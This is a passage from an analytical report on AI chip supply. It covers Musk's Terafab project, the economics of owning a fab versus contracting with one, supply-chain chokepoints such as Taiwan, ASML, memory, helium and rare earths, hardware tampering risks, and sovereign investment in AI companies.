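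The Austin schedule is even harder to reconcile. Musk wants a working test chip there in May or June 2027, a simple memory circuit called SRAM that chipmakers use to find faults in a new process. But Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* cites SemiAnalysis' forecast that the building's shell won't be complete until late 2027 and that installing the machines will take about six more months. Terafab may be able to make the test chip in another building, or with older lithography machines, but that would be less useful practice for a 14A fab.

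### Local opposition

Grimes County has about 29,000 people, and SpaceX expects the first phase alone to create 3,000 jobs. At a crowded meeting in June, residents objected to the likely effects on the environment and house prices and to the speed of the process, according to Manufacturing Dive. Some asked whether the project met the county's criteria for a tax break. In its application, SpaceX listed 62 properties with buildings, including homes and barns, and said it would probably demolish the buildings if it bought the land. It had not decided what to do with the old power station.

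Despite the objections, county commissioners approved a 35-year tax abatement, and the two school districts voted for tax limits worth an estimated $1.66 billion, according to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships. The state added a $30 million grant. The school tax programme requires only ten jobs in a county of this size, far fewer than SpaceX has promised.

SpaceX told the state that without the school tax limits it would probably build elsewhere, perhaps in Arizona. The comptroller accepted this, relying partly on confidential documents from the company. The limits are worth at most 3% of the planned investment, much less than the federal credit, which SpaceX could claim in any state. They could still have determined where SpaceX chose to build if the Texas and Arizona sites were otherwise equally good, but residents cannot check whether they did.

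### How many wafers are in a terawatt?

Musk's long-term goal is to produce a terawatt, or 1,000 gigawatts, of computing hardware a year. Manufacturing Dive puts current global supply at about 20 gigawatts. Suppose that each accelerator uses 2 kilowatts and contains two large chips, and that each wafer yields 36 good chips. All three numbers are illustrative. Then

1 terawatt ÷ 2 kilowatts = 500 million accelerators

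500 million × 2 ÷ 36 = about 28 million wafers a year, or 2.3 million a month

In *Terafab is bullshit*, the semiconductor blogger damnang2 equates 1 million wafers a month with roughly 70% of TSMC's output, which implies that TSMC makes about 17 million a year, including those made on older and much simpler processes. Terafab would therefore need to make 1.6 times as many wafers as TSMC, all on one of the world's most advanced processes.

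More favourable assumptions help, but not enough. The table shows what happens if 90% of chips work instead of 60%, or if the terawatt includes cooling and other equipment, so that each accelerator accounts for 2.9 kilowatts. The last column uses 20,000 wafers a month, which Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's Terafab* gives as the typical capacity of one phase of an advanced fab.

| Case | Wafers a year | Compared with TSMC | Fab phases needed |
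|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 28 million | 1.6 times | 116 |
| 90% yield | 19 million | 1.1 times | 77 |
| 2.9 kilowatts per accelerator | 19 million | 1.1 times | 80 |
| Both | 13 million | 0.75 times | 53 |

At $20 billion each, 116 phases would cost $2.3 trillion, or about 37 years of TSMC's 2026 capital budget. Tom's Hardware agrees that the cost would be several trillion dollars but says Bernstein's $5 trillion estimate may be too high, partly because of the bank's assumptions about the size and price of a fab.

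Memory would be an even bigger problem. An Nvidia B300 contains 96 memory chips in eight stacks. Assuming for illustration that a memory wafer yields 400 good chips, making 500 million similar accelerators a year would take 120 million memory wafers, or 10 million a month. Chips for cars and robots need much less memory, so the real number could be far lower, but three-quarters of the output is meant for data centres in space.

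Terafab's plans are smaller than its slogan. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* relays a report that the project has informally told equipment makers to expect about 700,000 memory wafers and 300,000 processor wafers a month. On the base-case assumptions, the processor wafers would supply about 130 gigawatts a year, an eighth of a terawatt. The memory wafers would rival Samsung's estimated total capacity for DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that suppliers and analysts doubted both the schedule and the demand.

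The first phase is a more useful test of the project. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and gets 36 good chips from each would supply 8.6 gigawatts of processors a year, more than two-fifths of current global supply. At a yield of 20%, it would supply 2.9 gigawatts. The first phase will probably make fewer processors than this, because the $16.8 billion also has to pay for packaging and possibly memory. But even a few gigawatts a year would matter to Tesla and xAI, so Terafab could be useful to its owners even if it missed its headline goal by a factor of several hundred.

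### Securing capacity without owning a fab

In July 2025, Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung that runs until 2033. Terafab's first phase would cost almost the same, but the contract lets Tesla spread its payments over several years instead of spending most of the money before it has a chip. Musk said the amount was a minimum and that Samsung would let Tesla help make the factory more efficient. A customer can therefore get some influence over a factory without owning it.

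Making wafers costs less than buying them if the buyer can keep its own fab busy enough. Tesla's $16.5 billion would buy 550,000 wafers at the earlier illustrative price of $30,000 each. The example fab from the previous section makes wafers for $22,700 each when full, counting depreciation and running costs but not research or licence fees. At 60% utilisation, the cost rises to about $33,800 and buying becomes cheaper.

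Prepayment can be expensive if demand then falls. During the chip shortage of 2021, Nvidia paid suppliers about $1.6 billion in advance and agreed to pay about $1.8 billion more. Demand for its gaming chips fell the next year, and it took charges of more than $1 billion for stock and orders it no longer expected to need. Nvidia owned no chip factory, so it didn't also have to pay to maintain an empty one.

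**Guaranteed purchases** move the risk of idle capacity from the foundry to the customer. AMD made its own processors until 2009, when it spun off its fabs as GlobalFoundries with money from Abu Dhabi. AMD promised to keep buying wafers, and in 2012 it had to pay $320 million to get out of orders it no longer wanted. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its most advanced process in 2018 because of the cost, and AMD moved its newest chips to TSMC. Despite its purchase commitment, AMD could switch when its supplier fell behind, which is much harder for a company that owns the fab.

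A customer can also **reserve a production line**, or part of one, by combining the two arrangements. Suppose a developer wants TSMC to build the $20 billion fab in the example and promises to pay the depreciation on any wafers it doesn't take. If it uses 60% of the capacity, it owes $1.6 billion a year for the rest. If it takes nothing for five years and TSMC finds no other customer, it owes the fab's full $20 billion cost. In every other case it loses less than an owner would. TSMC's engineers are responsible for the yield.

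But the foundry has to believe that the customer can pay. In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 memory wafers a month, more than Terafab's reported target. Letters of intent are normally not binding, and a memory maker would be unwise to build several fabs because of one. A developer that depends on new investment to pay its bills may have to offer cash in advance or find a richer company to guarantee its orders.

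What investors get from **minority stakes** varies more. Nvidia bought $5 billion of Intel shares in December 2025, at $23.28 each, giving it about 4% of the company. The two agreed to develop processors together, but Nvidia did not commit to using Intel's fabs or reserve capacity in them. The money covers about a quarter of Intel's capital spending for 2026. Nvidia may benefit from keeping a potential alternative to TSMC in business, but every other chip designer will benefit from that too.

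A stake in a particular fab can be more useful. Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which all need chips for cars, each own 10% of a fab that TSMC is building in Dresden. TSMC owns the rest and will operate the fab. An AI developer could pay for a larger share of such a fab in return for a fixed part of its output. Altman proposed something close to this in 2024, and TSMC would have accepted a similar arrangement at Terafab. This is probably the best choice for a developer with plenty of money and no manufacturing experience, if a foundry is willing.

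### When is ownership worth the risk?

The main argument for ownership is that foundries expand too cautiously for AI developers. An analyst quoted by ConstructConnect News gave tight capacity, especially at TSMC, as a reason a company might want its own fab. TSMC's caution may be sensible for TSMC and still leave its customers short of chips, because a missing wafer costs an AI developer much more than it costs TSMC, while an unused wafer would cost either company the same.

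Let D be the depreciation on a wafer, M the other costs of making it, and V its value to whoever owns the fab. Capacity is worth building if the chance of needing it is higher than

D ÷ (V − M)

In the earlier example, D is $16,700 and M is $6,000. A foundry that sells wafers for $30,000 should build only if it thinks the chance of selling them is above 69%. Suppose an extra accelerator is worth $5,000 to a developer after it has paid for memory, packaging and everything else. At a yield of 60%, one wafer supplies 18 accelerators, worth $90,000, so the developer should build if the chance of needing them is above 20%. If both think the chance is 50%, the developer should want the fab even though the foundry is right not to build it.

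Inexperience can eliminate this advantage. At a yield of 20%, a wafer supplies only six accelerators, worth $30,000, and the developer needs the same 69% chance as the foundry. A new manufacturer running an unproven process could easily have yields that low for a year or more. A guarantee to an experienced foundry gives the developer the extra capacity at a better yield, so owning a factory makes sense only if foundries refuse reasonable guarantees or can't build quickly enough even with them.

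They may well be unable to, because TSMC's current projects already need so many engineers and machines. But Terafab needs the same machines. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV systems, Musk thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries but did not answer directly. Assuming, for illustration, that one EUV machine can support 2,500 advanced wafers a month, Terafab's first phase would need about eight machines and a terawatt would need more than 900. ASML sold fewer than 50 in 2025. Terafab's buyers have asked some Japanese toolmakers to deliver within months, and any machines they get early might otherwise have gone to TSMC, Samsung or Intel. In that case Musk's companies would gain chips, but the world's supply might not grow much.

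Memory is a similar problem. Terafab plans to make its own memory eventually, but that needs a different process from processors, and Intel's 14A licence would not supply it. Until Terafab has a working memory process, it will have to buy memory from existing makers. Building processor and memory fabs together would mean learning two difficult businesses at once.

Finding enough customers is less of a problem for Terafab than it would be for OpenAI or Anthropic. Tesla and SpaceX need chips for cars, robots, satellites and xAI's models, and the small chips for cars would help while yields were still poor. But all of these customers depend on Musk, and most of the planned output is for orbital data centres, which SpaceX has not yet deployed at anything near that scale. If that business grows slowly, Terafab will need outside customers, who will want the proof of good yields that they have demanded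 from Intel.

Tesla can take the risk because it isn't relying on Terafab for its next two chips, AI5 and AI6. Samsung is expected to make AI6 in volume from around mid-2028. If Terafab opens two years late, Tesla will have lost money and time but will still have chips. A developer that built a fab instead of contracting with an outside manufacturer would have no chips to run its models on while it waited.

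## Where can the supply of AI chips be cut?

Most AI accelerators pass through Taiwan during production, and their memory, materials and manufacturing equipment come from a few other places. A war, an earthquake or an export ban in one of these places could stop production, even for a company that designs its own chips.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, for each stage of the AI supply chain. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

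| Stage | Score | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography machines | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production, by country | about 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Rare-earth processing, by country | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |

Akimitsu argues that the main danger is losing an input completely, because a price rise hardly matters when the input is a small part of a chip's cost. For example, TSMC could easily pay twice as much for electricity, but it can't make chips without it. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) put TSMC's power bill for 2024 at about $3 billion, less than 3% of its revenue.

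### Taiwan's chip factories

Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors range from about 60% to over 90%. Bloomberg Economics (2026) used 62%, based on 2024 production capacity. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) and Epoch AI both put TSMC's share at roughly 90%. The lower figure probably includes capacity at Samsung and Intel that AI chip designers have hardly used, so the higher one is a better estimate for accelerators.

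Production is also concentrated within Taiwan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimated that only two or three plants ran the 5nm process behind most AI chips at the time. In January 2025, an earthquake near Tainan, where TSMC has some of its most advanced plants, cost the company about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million). TSMC soon resumed production, so only a much stronger earthquake could cause a lasting shortage.

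A blockade could last longer. Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from natural gas that arrives by ship, and it has required importers to store only about 11 days' supply. The government would probably give chip factories priority, but the factories also need imported chemicals and spare parts.

Other manufacturers couldn't quickly make up for the loss. CNAS estimates that a new fab takes two to four years to build, and TSMC's 2nm capacity is booked through 2028. Bloomberg Economics expects stocks of finished chips to run out within weeks, but Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* describes a confidential 2022 industry report that found many large US technology companies could operate for several months. AI developers may have less in reserve now because they install chips as fast as they can get them.

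### What would a blockade or war do?

Bloomberg Economics modelled a blockade that stops all chip exports from Taiwan for a year. It assumed that factories using chips would cut output in line with the chip shortage, by 60% for advanced electronics, and that the United States and China would impose 50% tariffs on each other. Under these assumptions, world economic output would be 5.3% lower in the first year.

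In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, the United States fights China for a year, all trade between them stops, and China halts its own chip exports. Output of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75%, and the world economy loses $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of its output. The model assumes that neither country attacks the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons. Bloomberg Economics considered both scenarios unlikely in the near term.

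Other estimates are much lower. Vision of Humanity puts the cost of a blockade at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output in the first year. Bloomberg Economics may overstate the damage by assuming that manufacturers can't work around missing chips. But its war estimate leaves out shortages of Chinese minerals and may understate the effect of a crash in AI shares.

Neither estimate covers how much AI computing power the world would lose. CNAS reports that production of AI computing power is growing more than threefold a year. If it grows exactly threefold a year and owners retire no chips, next year's production will be twice all the computing power installed so far. The table shows the effect of a year-long blockade under these assumptions. The two-month stock is illustrative.

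| Case | Computing power after a year, as share of plan |
|---|---|
| No new chips | 33% |
| 10% of production continues | 40% |
| 10% continues, plus two months' stock of the rest | 50% |
| 38% continues, as in Bloomberg Economics' estimate | 59% |

Existing data centres outside the war zone could keep running, so AI services wouldn't disappear. But developers would have only a third to three-fifths of the computing power they had planned for, and they would fall further behind plan each year. The lower end is more likely at first because most chips made elsewhere still need packaging in Taiwan.

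*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post whose author admits to being uncertain, argues that a war over Taiwan might hurt China less than its competitors because China's own chip production would be disrupted less. The author doubts that China would gain much from capturing TSMC, because the fighting would probably destroy many factories and the engineers might refuse to cooperate. Bloomberg News reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable TSMC's lithography machines if China invaded Taiwan.

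Bloomberg Economics expects that restarting exports could take months if the fabs survived. If the fabs were destroyed, chipmakers would have to wait for new machines. Replacing a hypothetical 150 EUV machines would take more than three years of ASML's entire output at its 2025 rate.

### How much production has left Taiwan?

By late 2026, TSMC's first Arizona fab was the only plant outside Taiwan known to be making leading AI accelerators in volume. It runs a 4nm process, about a generation behind the one used for the newest accelerators. If it starts 20,000 wafers a month and TSMC as a whole starts about 400,000 at 5nm and below, the Arizona fab has about 5% of the company's capacity at those nodes. Both wafer figures are rough assumptions.

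The share should grow, as TSMC now plans 12 fabs in Arizona (Chen's *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*, 2026). But TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, and an unofficial government rule requires it to introduce its newest processes there first, according to Mickle. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in July that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity on the island (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026).

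Japan and Europe have contributed little so far. TSMC's first Japanese fab makes older kinds of chips, and its Dresden fab will too. Japan's Rapidus is still doing trial runs. Intel makes fairly advanced processors in Ireland, but they aren't AI accelerators.

Packaging has moved even less. Nvidia's first AI chip from Arizona, which it celebrated in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor is building a large packaging plant in Arizona but doesn't expect to start production until early 2028. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico. Its EMIB technology is probably the best alternative in the short term, but designers have to adapt their chips' packages to use it.

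Even without a blockade, a shortage of packaging can limit production of custom chips. CNAS cites reports that analysts cut their forecast for Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because TSMC's CoWoS packaging was in short supply. TSMC has since added capacity, and by May the shortage was easing.

### ASML's machines

ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography machines, depends on two German companies, Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers. A fire at ASML's Berlin factory in January 2022 damaged an area that made parts for EUV machines, though the company avoided a large loss of output.

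Losing ASML would stop new fabs long before it stopped existing ones. Installed machines can keep running, but they need ASML's engineers and spare parts. A foundry could stock common parts, but probably not a spare $200 million machine. The Dutch government can also block exports, which mainly threatens chipmakers in China.

ASML took about two decades to turn EUV from a research project into a product. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype that could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

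### Memory

The memory shortage of 2026 came from investment decisions and fast-growing demand, not from a war or embargo. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron cut spending on new plants in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. AI companies then wanted much more high-bandwidth memory, which needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Some memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, according to CNAS.

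SK Hynix now expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. The company benefits if customers believe this, but 14 major customers have made long-term agreements with it, according to Hsiao's *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* (2026). Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reported that these agreements cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

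Memory makers have little stock to draw on. TrendForce estimated that they held two to four weeks' supply in October 2025, down from at least 13 weeks a year earlier. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* judged that SK Hynix's new plants were unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027.

A conflict could make the shortage far worse. Two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) produce most of it in South Korea, within range of North Korean missiles. The third, Micron, is American but makes much of its HBM in Taiwan. SK Hynix uses a TSMC chip at the bottom of each HBM4 stack, so a blockade of Taiwan would reduce the supply of memory made in Korea too.

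### Helium and the Strait of Hormuz

Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and keep unwanted gases away from them. The Persian Gulf supplied about a third of the world's helium before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. The war mostly stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Taiwan was especially exposed. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, found that nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports in 2025 came from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier.

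In April, Epoch AI predicted that the loss of helium wouldn't stop AI chip production, because chipmakers could outbid other users. That prediction has held up. About 30% of the world's supply was still cut off in November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Yet SK Hynix had just reported record revenue, and TSMC had raised its sales forecast.

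Chipmakers kept producing partly by changing suppliers. By July, the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The switch reduced their reliance on the Gulf but made them dependent on the United States. China temporarily banned helium exports in July.

Helium stocks can cover only a short interruption. South Korea said in April that it had enough to last through June. Liquid helium slowly boils away, even in insulated containers, so companies can't easily store it for years. They can recycle some of the helium they use, but installing the equipment takes time.

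The closure also cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by around 70%. Epoch AI estimated that power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten chip factories. The war has therefore shown that the industry can survive losing one large supplier of gas and helium when others remain. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if Taiwan's factories stopped, because other countries can't replace them in a few months.

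### Gallium and rare earths

China produces almost all of the world's gallium and processes about 90% of its rare earths. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended that ban a year later and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Sales to US military users remain banned (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

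Rare earths are in a similar position. China introduced controls on some of them in April 2025, expanded the controls in October, then paused the expansion as part of a trade truce. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Both suspensions expire in January 2027 unless China renews them.

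A ban on gallium and rare earths would probably affect the equipment around AI processors before the processors. Gallium goes into power electronics and the optical links between racks, and chipmaking machines contain rare-earth magnets and protective coatings. Equipment makers could draw on their stocks for a while but would eventually struggle to build or repair machines.

Other countries could produce these materials. Akimitsu found that refining is the most concentrated stage of supply, while the deposits are spread much more widely. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of aluminium ore, so existing refineries outside China could extract it, though adding the equipment would take years. Stockpiling gallium in the meantime would be cheap. The United States uses roughly 20 tonnes a year, which would cost $20 million at an illustrative price of $1,000 per kilogram. Yet the Pentagon had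 no gallium in its stockpile when China first restricted exports in 2023.

### Tampering with chips

Someone could also supply a chip that appears to work but contains a hidden fault or a backdoor. For an AI developer, the worst results would be stolen model weights or many chips failing at a moment the attacker chose.

The best-documented cases of hardware tampering happened after manufacture. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers and installed surveillance tools. In 2024, Israel hid explosives in pagers sold to Hezbollah. Reuters reported in 2025 that US authorities had put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to find out whether they were going to China.

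AI chips could be tampered with during design or manufacture, but there is no publicly confirmed case of a foundry secretly changing a customer's AI chip. *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (Yang et al., 2016) describes a processor built with a tiny extra circuit that gave an attacker control after a rare sequence of instructions, which ordinary tests would be unlikely to trigger. In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had put spy chips on Supermicro's server boards. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. In 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its H20 accelerator, and Nvidia denied there were any.

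Designers can check the code and layout before sending the design to the factory, then compare the finished chip with its layout under an electron microscope. Puschner and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested the microscope comparison on four chips and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. The three they missed were all on the 28nm chip, the most advanced of the four. The comparison would be much harder at 3nm, and because it destroys the chip, a company can check only a sample.

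Other checks cover more chips but reveal less. Engineers can compare each chip's power use and timing with a trusted sample's. A chip can also use a secret key to prove its identity and show that it is running approved software, but this doesn't prove that the foundry left the circuit unchanged. Companies ship chips in sealed containers, track them and inspect them on arrival.

### What do custom chips and owned fabs protect against?

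A custom chip protects its owner from Nvidia's prices and delivery decisions, but most of the places where supply can be cut are earlier in the supply chain. Owning a chip factory outside Taiwan gives more protection than having a custom chip.

| Weak point | Effect of a custom chip | Effect of an owned fab outside Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Fabs in Taiwan | Untouched if TSMC makes the chip there | Removed for the owner's wafers |
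| ASML | Untouched | Moved: the owner must get its own machines and repairs |
| Memory | Moved: the developer or its design partner must reserve supply | Untouched unless the fab also makes memory |
| Packaging | Untouched if the chip uses CoWoS in Taiwan | Untouched unless the owner also packages chips elsewhere |
| Helium and minerals | Untouched | Moved: the owner must find suppliers and hold stocks |
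| Tampering | Moved from Nvidia to the design partner; foundry risk remains | Foundry risk moved in-house; design and shipping risks remain |

A custom chip gives its owner the right to look for a second foundry, as OpenAI is doing with Samsung. It also gives the owner a layout to check finished chips against, which Nvidia's customers don't normally have. But most of the design may be licensed blocks that the owner didn't write and may not be able to inspect fully.

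An owned fab can also create a new weak point. Terafab's single production site in Texas would be safe from a blockade of Taiwan, but a power cut there could stop every stage of production at once. In February 2021, a winter storm cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, which took more than a month to return to normal.

For most developers, a contract with a second foundry outside Taiwan would remove more risk per dollar than a fab would, as long as it also covered memory and packaging. The second foundry would have to be making the chip before a blockade began, because adapting the design afterwards would take too long. The developer would therefore pay for two versions of the chip and perhaps accept lower yields on one. Stockpiling finished accelerators is less practical, because they lose value quickly and a developer short of computing power has little reason to leave them unused.

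## Which states invest in AI hardware, and what are the risks?

Governments own parts of many companies that make AI chips, run data centres or develop AI models. The Gulf monarchies and Singapore invest mostly in American companies, while the United States and Britain buy stakes in chip companies at home. In return for its investment, a state may want things that a private investor wouldn't get, such as scarce chips, a data centre on its own land or goodwill in Washington. This can make the state more willing to invest in an AI company, but it can also make its money riskier for the company to accept.

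### Funds from the Gulf and Singapore

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has the widest holdings. The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched it in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) noted that MGX owned stakes in three leading AI developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In the first five months of 2026, MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round at Anthropic and a $122 billion round at OpenAI, and joined two more at Anthropic and xAI, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026) reported that by 19 November, just after Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq, MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake.

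MGX also owns data centres. With BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, it agreed in 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about $40 billion. The partners have since completed the purchase and committed another $5 billion to expand the business. In France, MGX plans a campus of up to 3 gigawatts with the AI developer Mistral and the state investment bank Bpifrance. MGX invests other investors' money as well as Abu Dhabi's. It closed a $49 billion fund in the summer of 2026, backed by regional sovereign funds, pension funds and other large institutions, according to 卜 in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*.

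Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's state investment fund, owned about four-fifths of GlobalFoundries in 2025. Abu Dhabi had helped create the company in 2009 by spinning off AMD's chip factories. GlobalFoundries doesn't make leading AI accelerators, but it supplies chips for cars, phones and the US military. In 2023 the Pentagon gave it a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion. So the United States has already accepted a foreign state as the main owner of a sensitive chipmaker, although most of its factories are on American or allied soil.

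Saudi Arabia invests through its Public Investment Fund (PIF), which set up Humain in 2025 to build data centres and AI products. Humain put $3 billion into xAI early in 2026, and the stake became SpaceX shares when SpaceX bought xAI. At home, Humain has moved more slowly than it promised. It once advertised 600,000 chips over three years, but the United States approved 35,000 in November 2025, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

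Qatar's sovereign fund, QIA, manages more than $580 billion and has invested in three Anthropic rounds since September 2025, according to Zawya. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that the first investment was a change of policy for Anthropic, which had previously ignored Middle Eastern sovereign funds. Qatar has also set up a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield to build AI data centres. Kuwait's fund, which prefers to invest abroad, joined the BlackRock partnership that bought Aligned. Of Singapore's two state investors, Temasek joined the same partnership and GIC co-led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May.

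Some of these states may now own a small part of Terafab, the chip factory SpaceX is building. Wallstreetcn reported in June that the Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti funds were putting billions of dollars into SpaceX's share sale.

### Stakes in exchange for subsidies

In August 2025, the US government agreed to buy about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. It paid with money that Intel was already due to receive: $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the agreement, so the government got a discount of about $1.9 billion. Intel had expected to receive the money without giving up any shares, but under the deal it no longer had to meet all the conditions attached to the grants.

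The US government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. The warrant makes it more expensive for Intel to sell the foundry. Intel warned its shareholders that having the government as an owner could hurt its foreign sales, which then made up about three-quarters of its revenue.

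A government can influence a company without any voting rights. About two weeks before the Intel agreement, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Trump dropped the demand after Tan met him and Intel handed over the shares. The government's power over Intel came from its control of subsidies, tariffs and public contracts, and the shares added little to it. But they give the government a financial reason to steer other companies' chip orders towards Intel.

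The Commerce Department has since used the same approach with smaller companies. It agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up working on a new light source for EUV lithography, in return for equity. It also awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, an AI company, to look for replacements for imported chipmaking materials. Stan (2026), in *SandboxAQ wins $500M US award to find chip materials*, reported that the government would get a non-voting minority stake, plus royalties if the work succeeds.

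Britain is investing much less. Its Sovereign AI fund bought a stake in OLIX, a London company that designs chips for running AI models, in a funding round of at least £100 million or $100 million. This was the fund's fifth equity investment, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said, "Countries that build chips will build leverage." But OLIX only designs chips, so Britain would still depend on a foreign foundry to make them.

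China's government spends more on its chip industry than any of these. Its third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), nearly the same as MGX's fund, and invests mainly in Chinese manufacturing.

| State | Main investors | Chips | Data centres | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | MGX, Mubadala, G42 | GlobalFoundries | Aligned, Stargate UAE, campus in France | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now SpaceX) |
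| Saudi Arabia | PIF, Humain | – | Humain's sites | xAI (now SpaceX) |
| Qatar | QIA | – | Venture with Brookfield | Anthropic |
| Kuwait | Kuwait Investment Authority | – | Partnership that bought Aligned | – |
| Singapore | GIC, Temasek | – | Partnership that bought Aligned | Anthropic |
| United States | Commerce Department | Intel, xLight, SandboxAQ | – | – |
| Britain | Sovereign AI | OLIX | – | Several start-ups |

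### OpenAI's autumn in Abu Dhabi

In September 2026, OpenAI set out to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early October, MGX was discussing a group of UAE funds that might invest up to $10 billion, and BlackRock was also in talks. Usually a lead investor negotiates the price of a funding round, but OpenAI had no lead investor and presented its valuation of about $1.4 trillion as fixed.

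Investors didn't accept that price, and later in October OpenAI cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, with UAE investors and the American firm Coatue leading the round (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). On 6 November, TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* relayed a report that the UAE group would invest several billion dollars and that SoftBank and Coatue were each considering a few hundred million. OpenAI closed the first $11 billion that day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The total had reached $15 billion by 12 November, according to a CNBC report relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That would pay for a quarter of a gigawatt of data centre capacity at Jensen Huang's estimate of $60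 billion per gigawatt.

On 2 November, four days before the first closing, Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's models help officials check permit applications against government rules, starting with food imports. Mubadala will work with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to analyse investments using the models. Inception42 will also distribute OpenAI's models to UAE businesses, schools and government bodies for five years. The fourth agreement concerns energy.

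There is no public evidence that the investment depended on these agreements. All four could make commercial sense on their own, since OpenAI wants customers and Abu Dhabi wants the models. But OpenAI was negotiating with a state that was its customer, the host of its data centre and probably its largest new investor, while other investors were hesitating. That would have made it harder for OpenAI to refuse the state's requests.

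### What do states get besides returns?

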